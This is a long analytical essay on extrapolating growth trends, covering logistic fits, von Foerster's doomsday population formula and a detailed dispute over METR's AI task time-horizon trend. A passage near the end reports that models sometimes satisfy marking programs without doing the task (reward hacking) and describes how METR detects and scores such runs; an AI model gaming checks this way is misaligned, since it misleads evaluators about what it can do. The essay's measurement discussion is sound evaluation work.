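Forecasts about AI have moved in the direction that the bias would predict. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062. By July 2026, the date in Metaculus's list of questions on the subject was October 2032. The forecasters evidently decided they had expected progress to be too slow. But the revision doesn't show that the later forecast is more accurate, or whether the forecasters had misread a curve or had good reasons for caution that later evidence outweighed.

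## Telling exponential growth from growth that will level off

Sceptics of the trend argument often point out, correctly, that no quantity in a finite world can keep doubling forever. This point is hard to use because growth that will soon level off looks almost exactly like exponential growth until it has covered much of the distance to its ceiling.

### The logistic curve

The standard model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, a kind of sigmoid, or S-curve. Let M be the ceiling, α the early growth rate, and t₀ the time at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. At time t the quantity is

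S(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the divisor is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly the same as E(t) = M × e^(α(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. If f is the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic has reached, then

S = E × (1 − f).

So a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. Ordinary noise easily hides a gap of that size. Farmer and Lafond estimated that the typical yearly shock to costs was larger than 10% for both solar panels and transistors.

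Fitting a curve to the data makes the gap even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the early growth rate from the same figures. An exponential with a growth rate about 4% below the logistic's early rate stays within about 1.3% of the logistic from 1% to 10% of the ceiling. When several models fit the data about equally well but predict different futures, statisticians call it an identification problem.

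The predictions soon separate. Three doublings after f = 0.10, the exponential is at 89% of the ceiling and the logistic is at 47%. After three more, the exponential is at seven times the ceiling and the logistic is at 88% of it. For something that doubles every two years, like transistor counts, two forecasts that nobody could tell apart at first would differ by almost a factor of two after six years and a factor of eight after twelve.

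### How uncertain a fitted ceiling is

A forecaster can estimate the ceiling from how much growth has slowed, but the estimate is imprecise early on. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is α × (1 − f), where α is the early rate and f is the fraction of the ceiling reached, so at 10% of the ceiling the rate has fallen by 10%. Suppose the forecaster knows α exactly, but the estimate of the present rate could be wrong by 5% of α in either direction. The estimated fall is then between 5% and 15%, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the present level. Halfway to the ceiling, the same error puts it between about 1.8 and 2.2 times the present level.

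Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured such errors by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. That accuracy is useful, but the data must reach the inflection point, halfway up, where growth stops speeding up. By then the forecaster can probably see the slowdown without a formula. The rule also leaves out the chance that the quantity does not follow a logistic curve.

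Fitted ceilings tend to be too low as well as uncertain. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 curves to historical data, and warned that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied, fairly, that this was within the expected error. But someone who accepts the program's first fit will tend to predict a plateau too early.

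A visible slowdown does not prove that growth will level off. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of the Covid-19 epidemic in Spain to the number of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. Spain had locked down in mid-March, and growth was clearly slowing. But the model gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring cases to a peak, and a 74% chance that cases would keep growing exponentially at a slower rate.

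A growth curve bends both when growth is leveling off and when it is shifting to a slower exponential rate. With the middle values of the researchers' estimates, cases go from doubling every 1.7 days to doubling about once a month. Anyone watching would see weeks of steady slowing and might well mistake it for the top of an S-curve.

Cases peaked around 18 April. This does not show that 26% was wrong, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. When Castro and colleagues generated noiseless data from their own model, very different futures still fitted the data from the growth phase.

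### Airspeed and successive S-curves

If early data can't reveal a ceiling, forecasters can make mistakes in both directions. One mistake is to assume that growth will continue, as the airspeed record illustrates. The official record rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965, doubling roughly every twelve years. At that rate it would now be over 100,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. An American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set the actual record, 3,530 km/h, in 1976.

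It was just as easy to make the opposite mistake and predict that aircraft speeds would level off too soon. The aircraft that set the 1939 record had a piston engine and a propeller, and propellers become inefficient as their tips approach the speed of sound. The record for piston-engined aircraft then stood for thirty years. But a jet flew at over 970 km/h in 1945, so someone who fitted an S-curve in 1939 could have been badly wrong about aircraft speeds even if they were right about the limit for propellers.

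Modis describes S-curves as cascading, with a new one beginning where the last ends. A series of them can look like a single exponential. If each new type of engine has three times the top speed of the last and arrives twenty years after it, the speed record triples every twenty years as long as new types keep arriving. Kurzweil's argument about chips relies on this pattern, but the next technology may never arrive.

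Scott Alexander (2026) says in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the final plateau came because ramjets, the last type of engine, reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything better. The second explanation is stronger than the first. The SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already flown at about 7,270 km/h, though it did not qualify for the record. Faster crewed flight was therefore possible, but governments stopped paying for it. To predict the plateau, a forecaster in 1965 would have needed to know about budgets as well as engines.

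### The formula that sent world population to infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. If t is the date in years, then

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The divisor reaches zero on 13 November 2026, so the population becomes infinite on that date. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, and it doubles whenever half of that time has passed. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years and the one after it takes 16. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it is faster than exponential growth, whose doubling time stays the same. Intelligence would also grow hyperbolically if, as Bostrom assumed, each improvement made the next one proportionally easier.

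Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore overcome its environment more easily and grow faster, rather than run short of food. They fitted their formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

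The exact date was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected some limit to stop the growth before the population became infinite. The formula is still a good test of how far a close fit to past data can be trusted.

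This table compares its values for the middle of each year with the population at the time.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |

For about thirty years, the formula's predictions were too low. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they were closer in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. The United Nations estimates that the world population is now about 8.3 billion (dpa-AFX, *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, 2026).

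The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total did. It peaked at about 2.2% a year in the mid-1960s and then fell, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. By 1980 the formula implied growth of 2.1% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. The total stayed ahead of the formula for more than another decade because the population had grown faster in the 1960s than the formula predicted. A forecaster who compared only the totals would have thought the formula was still doing well.

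In News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why the population formula that predicted doomsday in 2026 had fitted the past so well. Population growth sped up in recent centuries mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Once child mortality is low, it can't fall much further. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the same article, says the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a timeless law.

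Someone in 1960 could have worked out that the formula had to fail. Population growth is births minus deaths, and there were then about 35 births a year for every thousand people. Even if nobody had died, the population could not have grown by more than 3.5% a year unless the birth rate rose. The formula predicts faster growth than that from about 1999.

This calculation gives the latest date by which the formula had to fail. The population departed from it earlier because, as Cohen told Gibbs, people chose to have fewer children. That was harder to foresee, but counting births and deaths separately still helped. In 1958, United Nations demographers projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and the formula gives 7.0 billion.

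*End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, reports that a version of the formula with doomsday in about 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, so a good fit did not even determine the date.

### Plateaus that forecasters announced too early

Alexander is mainly concerned with people who expect growth to stop sooner than it does. He grants that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but argues that this doesn't necessarily happen at the moment someone is analysing them. One of his examples is the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly forecast in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that solar installations would level off, just as they were about to grow. The main scenario in the 2010 edition had the world reaching 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level in early 2015, and by 2024 it was installing about 600 gigawatts a year.

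Alexander exaggerates slightly when he writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Installations hardly rose in 2012 or 2018, but rapid growth resumed both times. Either pause could easily have been mistaken for a plateau. The agency also says its scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and are not forecasts. That excuses some of the error, since governments kept adopting new policies, but a reader who treated the scenarios as forecasts would have been misled for more than a decade.

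In 2010, the logistic formula gave no reason to expect solar power to level off. Solar panels then produced less than 0.2% of the world's electricity. Even if their ceiling were only 10%, they had reached less than 2% of it, so their percentage growth rate should have fallen by less than 2%. By 2024 their share was about 7%. If the ceiling is 25%, the growth rate should already be 28% below its early level, so there is a much better case for expecting a slowdown now than there was in 2010.

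Alexander's other example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where the rate is falling, its demographers keep predicting that the fall will slow, and the rate keeps falling. Birth rates are declining rather than growing exponentially, but the mistake is the same. Recent figures mostly support him. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025. The United Nations had expected 6.2, though the rate did not fall as far as its low scenario of 4.7.

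Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who found a long-term decline in fertility in 219 of 236 countries and territories and no clear sign of levelling off. They also note that the United Nations cut its projection of world population in 2100 from 11.21 billion in 2015 to 10.18 billion in 2024. The cut is weaker evidence than the birth rates, because population projections also depend on deaths.

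The demographers were right that the fall must slow. In the average country in that study, the number of births per woman fell by about 0.062 a year. A country that started at 2.2 and kept falling this fast would have no births after about 35 years. The fertility rate can't go below zero, but no one can work out from that whether it will stop falling at 1.6, 1.0 or 0.7. In 2025 it was 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. South Korea's rate stopped falling only when it reached 0.72 in 2023, and it has risen a little since.

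Alexander's first example is a sigmoid that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He chose all his examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they prove that people sometimes announce plateaus too early, but not that they do so more often than they miss real ones. To establish that, one would have to collect predictions of plateaus without knowing how they turned out, and count how many came true.

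### Knowing where the ceiling is

The forecasts that could have succeeded relied on knowledge other than the past trend. An engineer in 1939 could work out that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound, a demographer in 1960 could count births, and a defence official in the 1970s might have known that no government planned to pay for a faster crewed aircraft. The solar forecasts, by contrast, predicted a plateau when nobody had identified a nearby limit that would have justified it.

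Even a rough estimate of the ceiling is useful, because on a steep trend a large error in the ceiling causes only a small error in the date when the trend reaches it. For transistor counts, a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts that date by less than seven years. The main difficulty is finding an independent estimate at all.

A ceiling limits how long growth can last, but growth may stop well below it. Alexander uses epidemics as his example of a process that one can forecast by understanding how it works. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, but a national antibody survey found that only about 5% of people in Spain had caught the coronavirus by May 2020. The first wave ended because people changed their behaviour, which Castro and colleagues found hard to predict.

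The same distinction matters for AI. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, starts by observing that nothing grows exponentially forever, and accepts that the relevant question is when the curve will flatten. It lists five constraints: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world. It concludes that AI will level off at around human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude".

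These constraints are real, and any one of them could slow progress. But the post does not estimate the level at which each would stop it, so its ceiling near human knowledge is mostly a guess. It also treats the existence of a constraint as strong evidence that the constraint will limit growth soon. One commenter agreed that growth would follow a sigmoid and disagreed only about where it would level off, which he or she expected to be "at far stronger than human level".

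Alexander therefore has a good reply to critics who think the word "sigmoid" is enough to dismiss a forecast of continued AI progress. He asks them for a model of that progress, or a reason to reject his default for a process nobody understands, which is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. But his argument does not prove that AI will reach any particular level. People who predict human-level machines from a trend also need a reason to think that its ceiling is at least that high, and that money and effort will last until the trend reaches human level.

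The existence of human brains suggests that the ceiling for physical systems in general is high enough for a mind. But a particular method of building AI may have a lower ceiling, just as the piston-engined aircraft of 1939 could not reach 970 km/h but the jets of 1945 could.

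## The dispute over the AI task-length trend

Alexander thinks forecasters have announced some plateaus too early, including one in the best-known growth trend in AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They did the work at METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Their trend measures capability more directly than transistor counts do, because it tracks the tasks models complete rather than the hardware they run on. It is probably the best evidence for the trend argument, and statisticians have examined it closely.

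### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs. The time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. METR calculates the time horizon in four steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it relies mainly on an expert's estimate.
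2. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

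The curve in the third step is logistic, like the growth curves that level off, but here it describes success rather than growth. If t is the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 should complete 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

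A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new scores, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

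METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. Some of those estimates are shown below with METR's 95% ranges.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
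| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The doubling time depends on which models one includes. It is about 197 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

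METR then found that its program had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction, on 3 March 2026, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 11 hours and 59 minutes.

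### From 12 hours to a work month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The horizon would have to grow about 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings, to reach that from 12 hours. When it would do so depends on which of the three doubling times one uses.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
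| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

These dates use a corrected starting value but doubling times that METR calculated before the correction. The correction mostly lowered the estimates for the newest models, so the true doubling times should be slightly longer. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so this matters much less than the choice of starting year.

The starting value matters more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop comes from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. But it would also have been reasonable to leave these tasks out, which would have moved the earliest date from January to March 2027.

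The January date is hard to check against what has happened since. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in the spring of 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. This fits all three trends, which put the horizon at between 14 and 18 hours by the end of March. When METR added an early version of this model to its page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. By 20 November 2026, the three trends give horizons of about 33, 55 and 114 hours, which METR could not have told apart with the tasks it had in May.

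On that day METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found in the update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. All three trends are exponential, so this finding doesn't show whether AI will reach work-month tasks in early 2027 or a year later.

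### The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data fit a sigmoid, a curve that levels off, at least as well as an exponential. Kwa and colleagues had considered a sigmoid, but reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to data from 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated the inflection point as 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

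Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fits the horizons very closely. Its mean squared error is 27, a typical miss of about five minutes, while METR's exponential has a mean squared error of 340, a typical miss of about 18 minutes. But this comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, so the latest models largely determine the fit. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with its horizon of 173 minutes, counts about ten times as much as doubling GPT-4's true horizon.

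A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's scores at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so this curve must level off at around 200 minutes.

Models had already passed that level by 9 February 2026, the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. METR had published a score of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks in December 2025. The preprint's list ends with a model released five days before Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours on the enlarged set, and even the lowest of METR's adjusted estimates for it, a little over five hours, is well above 200 minutes. The single sigmoid's forecast was therefore wrong almost as soon as they published it.

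Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model, which is harder to dismiss. They treated a model's horizon as the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI began training its models to do with o1 in 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base capability and reasoning capability each follow a sigmoid over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. By their estimates, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Overall progress could look exponential for years because reasoning began improving quickly as growth in base capability slowed, much as jets took over from propellers. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would then level off.

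They support this with a proof that a product of several sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally flattens. The proof doesn't quite match the history they want to explain, because the percentage growth rate of a product of plain sigmoids can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. Their fitted formula can produce such a speed-up because its "1 +" makes the effect of reasoning negligible until reasoning has grown enough. So the formula is more plausible than the theorem, but its flexibility comes from extra parameters that they had to estimate from 15 models.

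The two-part curve stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both forecasts turned out to be too low. Doubling GPT-5's score on the enlarged task set every 197 days gives a horizon of only about 11 hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. METR also reported continued improvement in November, which is further evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a program can score.

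A separate METR investigation of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, provides further evidence against a plateau. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check whether the acceleration is likely to last.

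It would be unfair to judge Ge and colleagues only by later models' scores. They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that nobody can rule out either alternative from the data alone. But *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the title of their version for the machine-learning conference ICML, is a much stronger claim, and their evidence does not support it.

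### Four curves that fit the same past

Jonas Moss made the case for fragility more convincingly, and without announcing a plateau. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss reanalysed the results with item-response theory, which examiners use when students answer questions of unequal difficulty. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. This allows for the fact that two tasks can take people equally long and still not be equally hard for a model. Moss then tried four formulas for how ability changes over time:

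- a straight line, which means that the time horizon grows exponentially;
- a quadratic curve, which means that it grows faster than exponentially;
- a power law, which can bend either way;
- a curve that levels off at a ceiling.

All four fitted the past about equally well, including when Moss tested them on results left out of the fit. Their predictions were very different. On average, the horizon reached one month in September 2028 with the straight line, January 2028 with the power law and November 2027 with the quadratic. With the levelling-off curve it almost never got there. (The straight-line date is later than June 2027, although Moss's doubling time was also about 4.3 months. The data ended before Opus 4.6, and Moss may have counted a month as about 730 clock hours rather than 167 working ones.)

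The formulas diverge further over longer periods. The three curves that keep rising give average dates from December 2029 to July 2032 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters have used as a threshold for automating programming. Moss also tried a formula in which ability becomes infinite on some date. The data hardly changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when, or whether, this would happen.

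Thomas Kwa of METR replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law close to it. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit, though none of the smooth curves fit a visible bend around 2024 well. Older data does not settle the question if the process changed partway through. A forecaster who thinks reasoning models began a new trend has good reason to ignore GPT-2, but then has only about two years of data.

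### How much the horizons depend on METR's choices

METR's own analysis shows how sensitive a leading model's horizon has become to failures on short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all of those failures as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve cannot easily fit both unexpected failures on easy tasks and a decent record on hard ones, so the failures make the fitted curve shallower and stretch it towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

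Errors in the human times also matter. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, or 5 hours and 20 minutes on private tasks only. METR warned readers not to take these figures too seriously, since the method is itself an extrapolation.

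The small number of tasks was already a problem in 2025. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), LessWrong user shash42 points out that the leading models' horizons were then between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The task topics were public, so a company could have raised its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

These errors affect the doubling time much less than the horizons. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, and the line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed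 by more than 10%. The main exception would be an error that grows with the length of the task. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

Even a perfectly measured trend would be hard to interpret if some doublings of task length are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this in October with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of this relationship, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

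Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold jumps. This mainly affects models of GPT-4's era. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend, and their estimates for the most recent models were close to METR's.

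They also calculated an ability score for each model and rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's improved estimates of the horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability than of task length in hours. It would then be useful for judging whether models are improving, but less useful for predicting when they will do a month's work.

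Predicting that date depends on the relationship between human time and difficulty continuing beyond 30 hours, the longest task in the set. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. The range from 30 to 167 hours spans about 2.5 doublings. Models could cross it in a few weeks if difficulty hardly rises over that range, but if difficulty rises twice as fast as before, the predicted date moves from January 2027 to August, even if ability keeps growing as it has.

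The steepness of the chart's curve also depends partly on its scale. Gregory Lewis compares the chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and has risen in nearly a straight line. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), he argues that the two graphs are essentially the same but have different vertical axes. If so, whether capability grows exponentially depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers conceded about intelligence, though that choice does not affect when models will complete a particular kind of task.

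### Reliability, cheating and messy work

An employer who delegates a task usually wants better odds than 50%. On METR's formula, the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β),

which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6. Opus 4.6 was close to the lower value, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. From there to 167 hours is about seven doublings. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 89 days, models will reach a work month at that reliability in about November 2027, ten months after they reach it at 50%.

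The 80% figures are also in dispute. Moss originally claimed that METR's were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported about 15 minutes and Moss calculated less than one minute. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so it already accounts for much of this variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Moss withdrew part of the criticism but not the low estimates. METR's case seems stronger, but a single 80% figure deserves little weight when competent statisticians can differ by a factor of ten or more.

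Time horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with hardly any errors in the tasks or the marking. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

It is also hard to decide how to count cheating. Models sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review before correcting the scores. These decisions can greatly affect the results near the limit of the tasks. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, but one in six of those passes was a cheat. With a β of 0.6, its horizon is nearly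 16 hours if the cheats count as successes and 8 hours if they count as failures. Neither figure is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Employees usually know their project already and have to deal with colleagues and vague goals. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project well, could do in two hours. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the quality of the whole result. Performance also varies between fields, and Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

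METR's November update addressed some of this by adding more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the gap to training, because companies can automatically reward a correct program but not a good choice of research topic. If that explanation is right, the trend on METR's original tasks may continue for a long time without extending to work that depends on judgement.

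Ramez Naam argues that METR's trend already fails to carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds much shorter horizons than METR's chart would suggest. He writes that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is short, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But his evidence concerns the work a forecaster of human-level machines cares about, so it should count for more than another point on METR's chart.

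### What the data can decide

METR's data are good enough to show that models improved very quickly on well-defined software tasks. GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, and Opus 4.6's was several hours on every reasonable analysis. An error of a factor of two matters little compared with an increase that large. For this reason, Kwa still stands by the rate of growth, though he admits he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

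The data don't determine which curve the trend will follow from here. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth must become faster than exponential at some point. No task would be too long for a machine able to do everything people can do, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth would never reach. But he adds that one forecasting model's date for the automation of programming ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on how strong this effect is, and there is little data on its strength. The argument also depends on the assumption that such machines will exist, so it can't be used as evidence that they will.

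Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. If METR had three people attempt each of thirty month-long tasks, and all of them succeeded, just timing them would take seven and a half years of skilled work. Such tasks might also be a different kind of work, because most month-long projects involve other people, and Kwa notes that METR's original tasks include no conversation with a human. A machine that could program alone for a month might still be unable to do an ordinary programmer's job for that long.

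## From rising scores to a mind

A machine that could program alone for a month would be very useful, but concluding that it has a mind, or nearly has one, requires a further premise. If the conclusion is about capability, the premise is that rising scores bring machines closer to doing everything people can do. If it is about consciousness, the premise is that a machine that does those things also has experiences. There is now a good deal of evidence about the first premise and very little about the second.

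### Monkeys and rockets

Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Early success is progress towards a goal only if the path leads there, so people who call a program a first step towards AI are assuming that further steps can reach it. The comparison with a tree-climbing monkey came from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, as Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

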